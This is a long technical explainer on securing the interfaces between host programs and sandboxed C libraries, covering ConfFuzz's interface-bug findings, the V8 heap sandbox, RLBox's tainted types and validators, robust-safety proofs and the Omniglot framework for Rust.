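One-way interfaces have limits. BIND's statistics file is itself an output of the library, and a compromised library could fill it with false numbers or with text that attacks the next program that reads it. An image decoder can't be fully one-way because it has to return an image. It could come close by writing pixels into a fixed-size buffer that the host allocated, so that the host takes no lengths or pointers from it. This would prevent stray writes, but the image could still be wrong.

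### From a bug to an attack

The ImageMagick callback bug described earlier was one of 14 at that interface, and it alone was enough to make the sandbox useless.

The OpenSSL cases show how an attacker can exploit a safebox's interface. Lefeuvre and colleagues count at least eight research projects that isolate OpenSSL, or part of it, to protect its keys. Some isolate all of libssl. One function in libssl's interface takes a number and a pointer to a settings structure, switches on the bits in the settings that the number specifies, and returns the result. An attacker can pass a pointer to other memory instead. If the number is 0, the function returns whatever is stored there, which could be part of a key, without changing it. With any other number, the function can switch on bits there.

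Other projects isolate only the functions that handle keys, which leaves much less code to trust. One of these functions takes a pointer to a message, a pointer to a key and a place to put the encrypted result. An attacker can pass a pointer to the secret key as the message and a pointer to their own key as the key. The function then encrypts the secret key with the attacker's key, and the attacker decrypts the result.

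The function has the authority to make every access in this second attack, so checking that the pointers lead to valid memory wouldn't stop it. OpenSSL would have to record where its keys are stored and reject any message pointer that leads there. The current function keeps no such record, which is why Lefeuvre and colleagues say that the interface needs redesigning and not just a few more checks.

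ConfFuzz found a bug in `sudo`, the Unix command for running programs with administrator rights, that any user could trigger without a compromised component. The password-checking function saves the ninth byte of the password and replaces it with zero. If the user types a very short password, that byte lies beyond the end of the password's memory. The bug was about ten years old. After the researchers reported it, it was listed as CVE-2022-43995 in the public register of vulnerabilities.

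### Designing interfaces for distrust

Lefeuvre and colleagues derive eight guidelines from these patterns. Following the guidelines reduces the number of bugs but doesn't remove the need for checks. Many of them require major redesign of existing software.

- Keep resources separate. Each side should allocate and free its own memory and open its own files.
- Copy shared objects before using them, so that the component can't change them after the check.
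- Pass simple objects. If the host can't check a structure, it should keep the structure to itself and offer functions that each perform one safe operation on it. If that isn't possible, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.
- Let the trusted side allocate buffers. A host that allocated 256 bytes for a string knows where to stop looking for the zero byte at the end.
- Make callbacks safe to run at any time and on several threads at once. The stricter alternative is to let each call finish before the next one starts and to forbid callbacks during it.
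- State the order in which calls must arrive, and enforce it. A callback can also simply record a request, which the host's main loop handles later at a moment of its own choosing.
- Set memory to zero before sharing it, including the gaps that the compiler leaves between fields.
- Check incoming data before doing anything else with it, including acting on error codes.

Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend that the host and the component exchange file paths instead of open file handles, because it is hard to determine which side should close a shared handle. But if the component chooses the path and the host opens it with the host's own rights, the component can use the host to reach files it couldn't open itself, as happened with Tymshare's compiler. It would be safer for the host to choose the path or to open the file with only the component's permissions.

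### How much the count can tell us

ConfFuzz ran each program in a single process and assumed that a sandbox would share every buffer that a pointer at the interface refers to, though a real sandbox might share less. A WebAssembly sandbox that converts pointers correctly would also keep many of the stray accesses inside its own memory. But a real sandbox also allows mistakes that can't happen in an undivided program, such as forgetting to convert a pointer. The ConfFuzz paper describes the 629 bugs as "potential vulnerabilities" in its introduction.

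Most of these programs' developers also never intended them to withstand a hostile library. The count therefore indicates how much work a developer faces when adding a sandbox, not how many bugs remain after a careful developer has finished. A comparison exists for one scenario, libmarkdown in Apache, which RLBox's developers had already sandboxed. ConfFuzz rediscovered every bug they had dealt with, plus one caused by a difference in library versions.

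The bugs are also hard to count because ConfFuzz identifies duplicates by the sequence of function calls that led to the crash. One missing check can cause crashes in several places, and each would count as a separate bug. Developers might fix many of the 629 bugs with far fewer changes.

Other limitations push the number down. In 15 of the 39 scenarios, the job the researchers chose called fewer than half of the interface's functions. For the document viewer Okular and its PDF library, it called 24 of 379. For bzip2, they tested only decompression. ConfFuzz didn't look for leaks or double fetches, and it tested only partially for call-order bugs. It also understated the severity of some bugs it found. For example, it recorded the `sudo` bug as an illegal read, and the researchers discovered the write only when they examined the code.

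The most important limitation of ConfFuzz is that it detects only crashes and memory errors. If a component caused the host to open the user's private key file, or returned the wrong picture, AddressSanitizer would report nothing. The study is good evidence that memory-corrupting interface bugs are common in programs nobody has adapted, but it doesn't estimate how common the other kinds are.

### Evidence from deployed sandboxes

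Later evidence comes from *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 211 research works and 61 mainstream programs that divide themselves into isolated parts. To find the programs, Lefeuvre and colleagues searched 1,520 popular packages in the Debian version of Linux and identified at most 56 that do this. The survey isn't independent of the ConfFuzz study, because they share a lead author, but its evidence about deployed software comes from public bug reports.

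Those reports include interface flaws in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome. They also show that separation limited the damage from bugs that let attackers run code in OpenSSH and in Nginx's workers. The survey doesn't give a rate for either outcome, so we can't tell from it how often an attacker who takes over a component can also escape it.

Deployed programs tend to have more cautiously designed interfaces than research systems. Most communicate through messages, which copy the data and make it easier to check. OpenSSH's own protocol converts every object into a plain sequence of bytes and checks it. Nginx's workers send almost nothing to the master. Research systems have moved towards shared memory and ordinary function calls, which make it easier to divide existing programs but leave more for an attacker to corrupt. Most of them treat interface safety as someone else's responsibility,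 which Lefeuvre and colleagues call a misconception in their survey. A framework that tracks which memory belongs to which component can use that information to check pointers, but separately written code often lacks it.

Interface bugs are harder to avoid when a tool divides a program without a developer's help. The tool can identify which functions use which data, but not what the data means, so it has little basis for deciding whether a value is safe to accept. Dividing a program into very small parts has a similar drawback, because the boundaries then fall at internal functions that were never meant to deal with untrusted code.

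Outside researchers are paid to break the sandbox in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The sandbox confines the engine's heap, where JavaScript objects are stored, and the rest of the browser process is the host. According to *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a set of slides from the OffensiveCon conference, a typical attack on Chrome through V8 now needs three bugs: one in V8, one to escape the heap sandbox, and one to escape the separate sandbox around the whole process.

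Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* documentation describes a test mode that resembles ConfFuzz but works on the real sandbox. The mode lets a JavaScript program change any memory inside the sandbox, as an attacker with a V8 bug could. A filter then separates harmless crashes inside the sandbox from accesses outside it. Only a write that corrupts memory outside the sandbox counts as a violation. Information leaks don't count because the attacker is assumed to be able to read everything in the process already, for example through side channels.

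When Google began paying for bypasses of this sandbox in March 2024, the V8 team reported that nearly all the violations found so far were simple memory errors, such as missing bounds checks or the use of freed memory. The team found this encouraging because memory-safe languages and hardened libraries can prevent such errors, whereas the bugs inside V8 itself are mostly subtle logic errors. Chrome's hardened C++ library would already have stopped the property-name overflow described earlier.

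This seems to conflict with the claim in the ConfFuzz paper that fixing interfaces takes more than a few checks. But the V8 team had already done much of the redesign by replacing raw pointers in the heap with offsets or with positions in a protected table, which removes many opportunities for false pointers. It makes sense that missing checks would be prominent among the remaining bugs. The team also cautioned that its data set was "very limited".

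The evidence since then gives little indication of how common bypasses are. Google (2025), in its review of 2024, described two rounds of bypass rewards as steps towards the sandbox "eventually becoming a security boundary", which implies that it wasn't one yet. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records that in November 2024 the project revised the rules and rewards and published past bypass reports so that researchers could avoid submitting duplicates. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid just over $3.7 million to more than 100 researchers for Chrome bugs in 2025, and that the company credits this work with strengthening the V8 sandbox. Both that sum and the 337 valid reports that Google counted for 2024 cover Chrome bugs of every kind, so neither figure shows how many bypasses researchers found or whether they are becoming rarer.

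## RLBox's tainted types

RLBox uses the C++ compiler to find places where Firefox uses data from libjpeg without checking it. It gives each value from a sandbox the type `tainted<T>`, where T is the value's ordinary type, so an integer returned by libjpeg is a `tainted<int>` instead of an `int`. The rest of the browser's code is written for ordinary types, so if it uses a tainted value as an ordinary one, the compiler reports an error that shows the programmer where a check is missing. Without RLBox, programmers would have to search by hand for every place that needs a check, and anyone who edited the JPEG decoder later would need to know about all of the checks.

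C++ compilers already reject programs that confuse types, for instance by passing text to a function that expects a number. RLBox relies on these checks, so it needs no special compiler. In memory, a `tainted<int>` is a structure containing one `int`. The difference between the two types matters only during compilation, so tracking taint doesn't slow the program down.

### The rules

- Everything that comes out of the sandbox is tainted. This covers return values, the parameters of callbacks, and anything the host reads from sandbox memory.
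- Anything the host computes from a tainted value is tainted as well.
- The host can't branch on a tainted value, meaning use it to decide which code runs next, or pass it where an ordinary value belongs.
- Only numbers, tainted values and registered callbacks can enter the sandbox.
- To turn a tainted value into an ordinary one, the host has to use a validator or call a function whose name marks it as unsafe.

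Narayan and colleagues describe this as a simple, static form of information flow control. Information flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where that data, and anything computed from it, may go. This form is static because the compiler applies the rules before the program runs.

The ban on branching may look stricter than necessary, since a branch doesn't copy the value anywhere. But consider this loop, where `reported` is a row number from libjpeg:

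```
int row = 0;
while (row < reported)
    row = row + 1;
```

If `reported` is 900, `row` also ends up as 900, so the loop has copied the library's number into an ordinary `int` without assigning one to the other. Researchers call this an implicit flow. RLBox prevents it because a `while` condition must be an ordinary boolean, and a comparison with a tainted number doesn't produce one.

The rule about what may enter the sandbox protects the host's addresses. A pointer into the host's memory is neither a number nor a tainted value, so the compiler rejects code that passes one to the library. This stops accidental leaks like the one in Firefox's decoder setup. But ordinary numbers can enter freely, and the compiler can't detect whether one of them is secret.

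### Porting a single call

libjpeg's function `jpeg_read_header` reads the start of an image and fills in the structure that the library shares with the browser. Without a sandbox, the code looks roughly like this:

```
jpeg_decompress_struct info;
int status = jpeg_read_header(&info, TRUE);
if (status == JPEG_SUSPENDED) { /* wait for more data */ }
```

With RLBox, the browser can't call the library directly, so the programmer first changes the second line:

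```
auto status = sandbox.invoke_sandbox_function(
    jpeg_read_header, &info, TRUE);
```

With `auto`, the compiler infers the type of `status`. This version doesn't compile, because `&info` is a pointer to a structure in the browser's own memory.

 For this case, the RLBox source code from Mozilla, which develops Firefox, contains an error message saying that a program can pass "only tainted types, callbacks or primitive values such as ints". The message also suggests moving the allocation into the sandbox, which is the right fix here:

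```
auto info = sandbox.malloc_in_sandbox<jpeg_decompress_struct>();
auto status = sandbox.invoke_sandbox_function(
    jpeg_read_header, info, TRUE);
```

Now `info` is a tainted pointer to sandbox memory, and `TRUE` was acceptable from the start because it is a number. The compiler next objects to the `if`, because `status` has become a `tainted<int>`. The programmer has to add a validator, here called `check_status`, which accepts the three status codes that libjpeg may return and stops the program on any other:

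```
int checked = status.copy_and_verify(check_status);
if (checked == JPEG_SUSPENDED) { /* wait for more data */ }
```

The same thing happens further down in the decoder, where the browser multiplies two of the library's numbers to get the length of a copy. In the version in Narayan and colleagues' slides, both factors are tainted, so the product is too. The multiplication compiles, but the call to the copying function `memcpy` doesn't, because `memcpy` takes an ordinary number as the length. The programmer only has to check that the product fits the output buffer, without checking each factor separately.

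Several functions have changed their names since the 2020 paper.

| Purpose | 2020 paper | Current name |
|---|---|---|
| Call a library function | `sandbox_invoke` | `invoke_sandbox_function` |
| Allocate sandbox memory | `sandbox_malloc` | `malloc_in_sandbox` |
| Register a callback | `sandbox_callback` | `register_callback` |
| Check a value and unwrap it | `verify`, `copyAndVerify` | `copy_and_verify` |
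| Unwrap a value without a check | `unsafeUnverified` | `UNSAFE_unverified` |
| Use the types without isolation | `None`, `None_DynLib` | noop and dylib sandboxes |

The current version also adds the kind of sandbox to the type, as in `tainted<int, Sbx>`. The clearer error messages came with a rewrite in C++17, a newer version of the language. Narayan and colleagues considered them essential for other developers, who would otherwise have seen many generic compiler errors.

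### What each operation does

RLBox allows many operations on tainted values without a validator, because they can't harm the host as long as the result stays tainted. Some of these operations need a runtime check.

| Operation | At compile time | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| Assign one tainted number to another | Allowed | No check |
| Add a tainted number to any number | Allowed; the result is tainted | No check |
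| Index an array in sandbox memory | Allowed; the result is tainted | The element must lie in sandbox memory |
| Follow a tainted pointer | Allowed; the result is tainted | RLBox converts the pointer and keeps it inside the sandbox |
| Branch on a tainted value | Error | |
| Pass a host pointer to the library | Error | |

When the host indexes an array in the sandbox, RLBox checks only that the element's address is in sandbox memory, not that the index is within the array's bounds. If the host asks for element 500 of a 10-element array, it may read part of an unrelated object in the sandbox. But a compromised library could have put the same bytes in the array, and the result is tainted either way.

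Pointers work similarly. RLBox checks a tainted pointer when creating it, so the host can read and write through the pointer without reaching the host's own memory. In the research prototype, these checks were mostly masks, like those in software fault isolation. Masking keeps a forged pointer inside the sandbox, so even if it points to the wrong place, the host can damage only the library's data.

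RLBox also has to translate between the host's and the sandbox's layouts for pointers and structures. If a structure holds a pointer followed by a `long`, one of C's integer types, the integer starts at byte 8 in a 64-bit Linux program, where each field takes up 8 bytes, but at byte 4 in WebAssembly, where each takes up 4. All access to the structure goes through RLBox's operators, which can find the right position and swizzle any pointer they read or write, even one several levels down. A C++ library cannot list a structure's fields by name, so Narayan and colleagues wrote a plug-in of about 100 lines for the Clang compiler that generates the necessary descriptions.

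RLBox leaves a shared structure in sandbox memory and reads only the fields that the host uses. Some other tools copy the whole structure, along with everything it points to, each time it crosses the boundary. These tools usually need programmers to state the length of every array. RLBox's approach saves programmers this work and reduces copying, but it makes double fetches possible.

A pointer can start inside the sandbox while its buffer runs past the sandbox's end, so functions that handle whole buffers need further checks. In Debian's *rlbox_stdlib.hpp*, RLBox has its own version of `memset`, the C function that fills memory with a single byte value. The compiler checks that the destination is a tainted pointer to memory the program may change. At run time, RLBox also compares the number of bytes with the sandbox's total memory.

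Sometimes the host needs an ordinary pointer to a sandboxed buffer, for example to hand decoded pixels to the rest of the browser without copying them. Firefox's version of RLBox provides `unverified_safe_pointer_because` for this. The programmer has to give the buffer's size and a written reason why skipping validation is safe, and RLBox checks that the buffer doesn't cross the edge of the sandbox. According to Mozilla's source code, the function doesn't accept pointers to pointers, since the second pointer would reach the host unchecked.

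### Callbacks

A library can call only the host functions that the host has registered, and registration forces these callbacks to treat their input as untrusted. In Mozilla's source code, a callback's first parameter must refer to the sandbox, and its other parameters and any return value must be tainted.

This affects the callback for skipping input, which used to accept a request to skip -5,000 bytes. Its comparison of the number of bytes requested with the number remaining no longer compiles, because the requested number is tainted. The programmer has to write a validator, and has to work out without the compiler's help that it should reject negative numbers.

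RLBox gives the library the address of a trampoline instead of the callback's real address. A trampoline is a small piece of code that stands in for the host function, and RLBox records which function each one leads to. When the library calls the trampoline, RLBox marks the arguments as tainted, converts any pointers and calls the host function. A sandbox in Firefox has room for 64 callbacks.

libjpeg used to store the address of the browser's decoder object and hand it back with each callback. RLBox's rule against host pointers makes this a compile-time error, so the browser has to keep the address somewhere else. Narayan and colleagues put it in thread-local storage, where a variable has a separate value for each thread. Before calling libjpeg, the browser stores the address of the decoder for the current thread. If libjpeg calls back on that thread, the callback finds the address there.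 The library never learns the address and can't replace it with a counterfeit, and it can't pass one image's decoder to the thread working on another.

They also moved the processor state saved by `setjmp` into thread-local storage, because they found no easy, portable way to validate it. libjpeg needed no further change, since only the browser's error callback uses this state. But the PNG library, libpng, calls `longjmp` itself, so they gave it a trampoline that calls back to the browser, which makes the jump using its own copy of the state.

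A compromised library can still invoke the error callback before the browser has saved any state. RLBox lets the host unregister a callback, or have it unregistered automatically at the end of a block of code. The host could register the error callback only after `setjmp` and remove it once decoding ends. The compiler doesn't enforce this, so the programmer has to notice that the order matters.

### Moving a library into a sandbox

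Narayan and colleagues convert a decoder in stages, so that Firefox compiles and passes its tests after each one. Converting the whole decoder at once would produce many errors, and the programmer couldn't test anything until they had fixed them all.

1. The programmer creates a noop sandbox, which provides no isolation and simply passes calls to the ordinary library. RLBox's type rules already apply in full.
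2. The programmer converts each call to the library and moves shared structures into memory that RLBox allocates. `UNSAFE_unverified` temporarily silences the errors about tainted values.
3. The programmer replaces these unsafe uses one at a time with validators, registered callbacks or operations that are safe on tainted values.
4. The programmer switches to the dylib sandbox, which loads the library separately but still doesn't isolate it. Any call that bypasses RLBox now fails when the program is built, because the library is no longer part of it.
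5. The programmer turns on a sandbox with real isolation.

In the second stage, most of a function can stay as it is thanks to one added line:

```
jpeg_decompress_struct& mInfo = *(p_mInfo.UNSAFE_unverified());
```

This makes `mInfo` an ordinary name for the structure in RLBox's memory, so the old code below it still compiles. In the third stage, the programmer moves the line down the function, one statement at a time. Each statement that ends up above the line must use the tainted pointer instead of `mInfo`, which may produce a new error to fix. When the line reaches the end of the function, the programmer can delete it.

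A programming exercise from UT Austin puts these steps in a different order. Students first isolate a small library, using `UNSAFE_unverified` wherever the compiler reports an error. They confirm that an input that used to crash the application no longer does, and then write the checks. This gives a visible result sooner, but the application trusts everything the library returns until the checks are in place.

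The noop sandbox doesn't reproduce every aspect of a real one. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, a guide for Firefox developers, warns about libraries that keep a callback's address in a global variable. Under WebAssembly, each sandbox has its own copy of the library's data, including that variable. With the noop sandbox, all the sandboxes share one copy, so if Firefox has two open, the second can overwrite the address that the first stored.

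So far this has been harmless in Firefox. All the sandboxes for a given library register the same callbacks in the same order, and the noop sandbox assigns trampolines by position. The second sandbox therefore overwrites the address with an identical one, and the trampoline uses thread-local storage to find the running sandbox. If a programmer changed the order or stored something specific to one sandbox in the variable, callbacks could reach the wrong sandbox. Mozilla says its automated tests don't cover this configuration, which Firefox uses only on some less common processors and when developers turn sandboxing off.

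### Ways around the types

C++ programmers can use `reinterpret_cast` to override the type rules and treat a tainted value as an ordinary one. Narayan and colleagues say they can't prevent such deliberate misuse, but they aim to prevent accidents. For example, C++ automatically converts any ordinary pointer to a general-purpose type called `void*`. RLBox puts the whole pointer inside the tainted type, as `tainted<T*>`, so that this conversion can't remove the taint unnoticed. Programmers with a legitimate reason to change a tainted value's type can use `sandbox_reinterpret_cast`, and Mozilla's source code shows that the result stays tainted.

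`UNSAFE_unverified` also bypasses the rules, but reviewers can search for it. Ideally, no calls to it would remain by the end of a migration, although Narayan and colleagues accept some for performance, such as those for pixel buffers.

Lefeuvre and colleagues object that RLBox isn't a general solution, because it depends on strong types that languages such as C don't have. They also point out that it requires substantial manual changes and rules out some common ways of writing C and C++. The first objection applies only to the host, since RLBox was designed for unmodified C libraries. Even the host may need only a little C++. Narayan and colleagues used RLBox in a module for Apache, a server written in C, without converting the whole server to C++. The second objection is harder to answer, because RLBox works by having developers change the host's code.

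RLBox doesn't support C++ library interfaces, so Mozilla wrote C wrappers around the font library WOFF2. The wrappers also avoid two common integer types that RLBox didn't handle cleanly on Windows.

### Which interface bugs RLBox covers

Lefeuvre and colleagues rated RLBox against their eight classes of interface bug.

| Class | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed addresses | Partial | RLBox blocks host pointers, but old data in unfilled fields and gaps can still leak |
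| Exposed confidential data | None | The types don't distinguish secret numbers from others |
| Corrupted pointer | Full | Tainted pointers can't lead outside the sandbox |
| Corrupted index | Partial | The compiler demands a check, but the check may be wrong |
| Corrupted object | Partial | RLBox can check that a string ends properly, but most objects need manual checks |
| Assumed call order | Partial | The host can unregister callbacks, but the developer has to spot the problem |
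| Corrupted lock | None | The threads would need a different way to cooperate |
| Change after the check | None | See below |

Full coverage of corrupted pointers means that such pointers can't make the host access its own memory. A tainted pointer can still point to the wrong object inside the sandbox, such as another picture's pixels. Lefeuvre and colleagues suggest combining RLBox with a tool that detects the use of uninitialised memory, which they say would give nearly complete protection against exposed addresses.

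The rating for changes after the check seems too harsh, and "partial" would be fairer. In the text of the same paper, Lefeuvre and colleagues list RLBox's practice of copying data out of shared memory before checking it as a defence against this bug. This works as long as the host uses only the copy. But a programmer can still read the original again later, and Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that some double fetches may remain.

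## Validating data as it leaves the sandbox

The browser needs libjpeg's row number as an ordinary integer to decide whether to draw another row and where to put it. The programmer therefore has to write a validator, a small function that checks the number and returns it untainted.

In simplified form, a validator for the 1,000 by 800 image might look like this:

```
unsigned int row = info->output_scanline.copy_and_verify(
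    [](unsigned int r) {
        if (r > 800) abort();
        return r;
    });
```

The part that starts with `[]` is a lambda, C++'s term for a function written where the program uses it. If the library reports row 900, `abort` stops the program. A real browser would do better to skip the image and keep running.

### Copying before checking

`copy_and_verify` copies the row number into the host's memory before it runs the validator, which prevents a double fetch as long as the browser uses only the copy.

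The 2020 version of RLBox had two functions for validating data from the sandbox. `verify` handled simple values that were already in the host's memory, such as a number returned by a function, and `copyAndVerify` handled data in shared memory. Using `verify` on shared data would have reintroduced the double fetch, so Narayan and colleagues made it a compile-time error, with a message to use `copyAndVerify` instead.

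The host has to copy everything the validator examines. Suppose a validator checks that a string ends with a zero byte. If the host copied only the pointer to the string, the characters would still be in the sandbox, and the library could overwrite the zero after the check.

### Freezing values that the host reads repeatedly

A single copy is enough when the host reads a value in one place, but Firefox often read and wrote the same field in several functions. Narayan and colleagues tried keeping the checked values in local variables, but this "quickly became intractable". Each function would have needed access to the copy, and each write would have had to update both the copy and the original.

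RLBox's `freeze` operation does this bookkeeping for the programmer:

1. The programmer marks a variable or field as freezable. RLBox then refuses to let the host read it until the host has frozen it.
2. `freeze()` copies the current value into the host's memory.
3. Whenever the host uses the value, RLBox checks that the original in the sandbox hasn't changed.
4. If the host writes a new value, RLBox updates both the original and the copy.
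5. `unfreeze()` lets the library change the value again.

If the browser freezes the row number at 799 and another thread changes it to 900, RLBox detects the difference the next time the browser uses the number. The browser has to unfreeze the number before asking libjpeg for more rows, because libjpeg needs to update it.

A frozen value still needs a validator, because freezing only stops the value from changing. A row number frozen at 900 is still outside the picture. The repeated comparisons also take time, so RLBox applies them only to fields that the programmer has marked. The programmer therefore has to notice which fields the host reads more than once.

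### Using pixels without a check

`UNSAFE_unverified` (originally `unsafeUnverified`) removes the taint without checking anything. Most uses are temporary, but Narayan and colleagues accept a permanent one for decoded pixels. Firefox passes the pixel buffer to its rendering code directly from sandbox memory. This avoids copying 3.2 million bytes for the 1,000 by 800 image.

They consider this safe because pixel data is an array of bytes that needs no complex decoding. Each byte gives the strength of a colour, and any value from 0 to 255 is acceptable. The host doesn't use the bytes as addresses or lengths. If the library changes a pixel while the browser is reading it, the user sees a different colour.

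This reasoning covers only the contents of the buffer, so the host still has to check the buffer's address and size. The reasoning also depends on what the bytes mean. Some image formats store each pixel as a position in a table of colours. If the host did the lookup itself, a pixel value of 200 with a 16-colour table would make it read past the table's end, so such pixels would need a validator.

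### Two styles of validator

Most of the validators that Narayan and colleagues wrote either check that the library's output meets the library's specification or protect an invariant of the application. An invariant here is a condition that the browser's own code needs to be true.

The row number must give a write offset that leaves room in the buffer for a full row of pixels. The buffer holds 3,200,000 bytes and a row takes 4,000, so the offset must be between 0 and 3,196,000. A validator in the first style checks the offset after the browser has multiplied the row number by the width.

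Under the libjpeg specification, the row number is at most the height of the image. A validator in the second style, like the example at the start of this section, compares the row number with 800, the height that the browser recorded when it allocated the buffer.

With the correct width of 1,000 pixels, the two styles give these results:

| Row reported | Offset in bytes | Browser's invariant | Library's specification |
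|---|---|---|---|
| 799 | 3,196,000 | Accept | Accept |
| 800 | 3,200,000 | Reject | Accept |
| 900 | 3,600,000 | Reject | Reject |

Both checks reject row 900, but only the specification check accepts row 800. libjpeg legitimately reports 800 when it has finished all the rows, and the browser's loop then stops before it writes anything. Accepting 800 is therefore correct, but it is safe only because the loop has its own test. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that this style of check assumes Firefox's decoder behaves correctly whenever libjpeg does.

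That assumption is risky if the specification is incomplete. In the callback for skipping input, for example, a programmer who checked only what the documentation said might not think of negative numbers. A validator that protects the browser's invariant would require the new reading position to stay inside the input buffer, which rules out negative jumps even if the programmer never considered them. But the first style requires the programmer to find every use of the value and to revisit the validator when the browser's code changes. For a status code that affects many later decisions, checking it against the library's specification may be more practical.

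### A validator that passes the wrong numbers

Narayan and colleagues' example of the second style checks only the row number, but a compromised library can change the width too, because it is in the same shared structure. The first style can also fail, even though it checks the offset computed from both numbers.

Suppose the row number and the width are 32-bit unsigned integers, and the library sets both to 65,536. Their product is 4,294,967,296, which is one more than the largest number that 32 bits can hold, so it wraps around to 0. Multiplying by 4 bytes per pixel still gives 0. RLBox allows arithmetic on tainted numbers, so these multiplications happen before the validator runs. The validator receives an offset of 0, which is the correct offset for the first row, and accepts it.

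If the browser uses only this offset, the write starts inside the buffer. The danger is code that uses the row number or the width again. For example, a function that recalculates the offset with 64-bit integers would get 17,179,869,184 bytes, which is 16 GiB past the start of the buffer.

The width can cause an overflow even without wrapping. If the library reports row 12 and a width of 65,536, the offset is 3,145,728 bytes, which is within the limit. But if the browser also uses the width to decide how much to copy, it copies 262,144 bytes instead of 4,000 and writes 207,872 bytes past the end of the buffer.

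The width therefore needs its own bound. Before multiplying, the browser could compare the width with the 1,000 pixels in its own records and check the row number separately. More simply, the browser could use its own width and never read the library's.

### Who checks the validators?

RLBox would accept every faulty validator described so far. It would also accept this one:

```
[](unsigned int r) { return r; }
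```

The compiler verifies that a validator exists and returns the right type, but it cannot verify that the check inside is sufficient. Narayan and colleagues assume in their attacker model that validators are correct, so RLBox's protection depends on correct validators, which they found the hardest part of the work. To write one, a programmer must understand what a value means to both the library and the browser.

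In *The Road to Less Trusted Code* (2020), Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in a validator is often a security bug. They respond that validators are rare and short, with 2 to 14 per library in the original study and an average length of two to four lines. Validators are also explicit, so a security engineer can review them without reading the rest of the decoder.

This is an improvement because it gives reviewers a check to examine. But even a short validator can be hard to get right. The comparison that let through a request to skip -5,000 bytes was a single line, and so is the offset check that accepts 65,536 times 65,536. Reviewers also have to look outside the validator to learn how large the buffer is and whether other code uses the width.

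One validator in Garfinkel and colleagues' article must check that an address from libjpeg's shared structure belongs to a real decoder object that no other thread is using. The check might take only a few lines of code, but the browser would need to record every decoder and its thread. Keeping the address in thread-local storage makes this validator unnecessary.

Besides reviewing code, programmers can use existing tools that search for missing or faulty checks on untrusted data, as Narayan and colleagues suggest. Garfinkel and colleagues propose that library authors distribute validators with their libraries, so that the developers of each application wouldn't have to write their own. These validators could check data against the library's specification, but developers would still need to write some themselves, because a library's author wouldn't know the size of a buffer in someone else's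 program.

### Proving that the host is safe

*The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing* (Sammler, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical proof that a sandboxed component can't make a host break its safety rules. The proof applies only if the host's own code has been formally verified. It also covers the checks at the boundary.

They call this property robust safety and express the rules as a policy on system calls. In one example, an imaginary operating system has a function for printing numbers that overflows a kernel buffer if the number is greater than 999. The policy forbids the program from calling this function with such a number. The sandboxed code can't make system calls itself and can't write to the host's memory, but it can send the host any value it likes.

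Every value from the sandbox has the type `any`, which gives the host no information about it. Sammler and colleagues' main theorem is that if the type system accepts the host's code under this assumption, no run of the whole program violates the policy, whatever the sandboxed code does. They checked their proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

Working only with `any` would be awkward, so other functions convert values to more useful types. The one for the printing example returns a number if it is below 1,000 and otherwise halts. It plays the same role as an RLBox validator, but its type specifies that the result is below 1,000. If a programmer mistyped the limit as 10,000, the function would no longer satisfy its type and verification would fail, whereas the compiler wouldn't detect the same mistake in an RLBox validator.

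Their conversion for shared structures copies each value into the host's memory, for the same reason `copy_and_verify` does. For pointers, it checks that the address belongs to the sandbox. This check works only if sandbox addresses never become host addresses, even after the program frees and reuses the memory. Otherwise, a pointer could pass the check and later point into the host's memory.

Some values can't be checked just by looking at them. A file handle, for example, is a small integer that doesn't show whether the file is still open. The host therefore keeps the real handles in a private table and gives the component a key for each one. When the component returns a key, the host looks it up and removes the entry. The host stores the handle again under a new key after reading from the file, but not after closing it. The component can't use a closed file because its key is no longer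 in the table. This also prevents one of the call-order mistakes that RLBox leaves to the programmer.

Narayan and colleagues object that this approach gives meaningful guarantees only if the application has been formally verified, whereas RLBox needs only local validators. This is a serious limit in practice, because the proof concerns a small, idealised language, and applying it to Firefox would mean verifying the browser's own code as well as the few lines at the boundary. The approach also aims only to stop forbidden system calls, so the host may still crash, and the model lets the sandboxed code read the host's memory.

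Verification is more practical in languages designed for it. *Robust Safety for Move* (2021) applies the same property to Move, a language for blockchain programs. The paper adds a tool, used alongside Move's existing verifier, that checks whether sensitive references leak to an attacker's code.

### When isolation isn't enough for Rust

The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects most code that could corrupt memory. If a Rust program calls a C library, the compiler can't check what the library does, so the programmer has to mark the call as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. In *Building Bridges*, Schuermann, Toubes and colleagues (2025) present Omniglot, a framework that runs such a library in a memory sandbox and checks that the data it returns follows Rust's rules.

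The sandbox alone doesn't protect the Rust program, because Rust's compiler relies on every value being valid for its type. A Rust boolean is one byte that must be 0 or 1. Many C programs define booleans as ordinary integers, so even a library without bugs might return 2. Using that byte as a Rust boolean is undefined behaviour, which means the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

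Schuermann and colleagues show how this could corrupt memory. Their program has a message type with two forms. An encrypted message contains a boolean, a pointer and a length, while an unencrypted message contains a text string. To save space, the compiler also uses the boolean's memory to record the message's form. A value of 0 or 1 means the message is encrypted, and 2 means it isn't. If the library returns 2 as the boolean, the program reads the encrypted message's pointer and length as a text string. It may then read outside the data or use memory that it has already freed.

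The compiler isn't required to use the number 2 for this, although it did on 32-bit platforms when the paper was written. According to the paper, other optimisations often happen to prevent the crash in simple cases like this one. But a programmer can't fix the problem by testing the boolean afterwards, because the compiler may assume that every boolean is valid and remove the test.

Omniglot avoids this by receiving the byte as a type that allows any value. It checks that the byte is 0 or 1 and only then converts it to a boolean. Any other value produces an error.

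### Omniglot's checks on shared memory

Pointers from the library go through three stages, and the Rust program can do more with them at each one.

| Type | What Omniglot has checked | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pointer | Nothing | Store the address or pass it back |
| `OGMutRef` | The address is properly aligned, and the whole object lies in the library's memory | Write to the object |
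| `OGVal` | The contents are valid for the object's type | Read the object |

The check on the contents depends on the type. Text must be valid UTF-8, the encoding that Rust uses for strings. Any byte is a valid 8-bit integer, so the compiler can remove that check. Omniglot never accepts a Rust reference from the library's memory, because you can't tell from a reference's bits where it came from or how long it will remain usable. The program can instead keep the real reference in its own memory and give the library a stand-in value, an approach similar to Sammler and colleagues' table of file handles.

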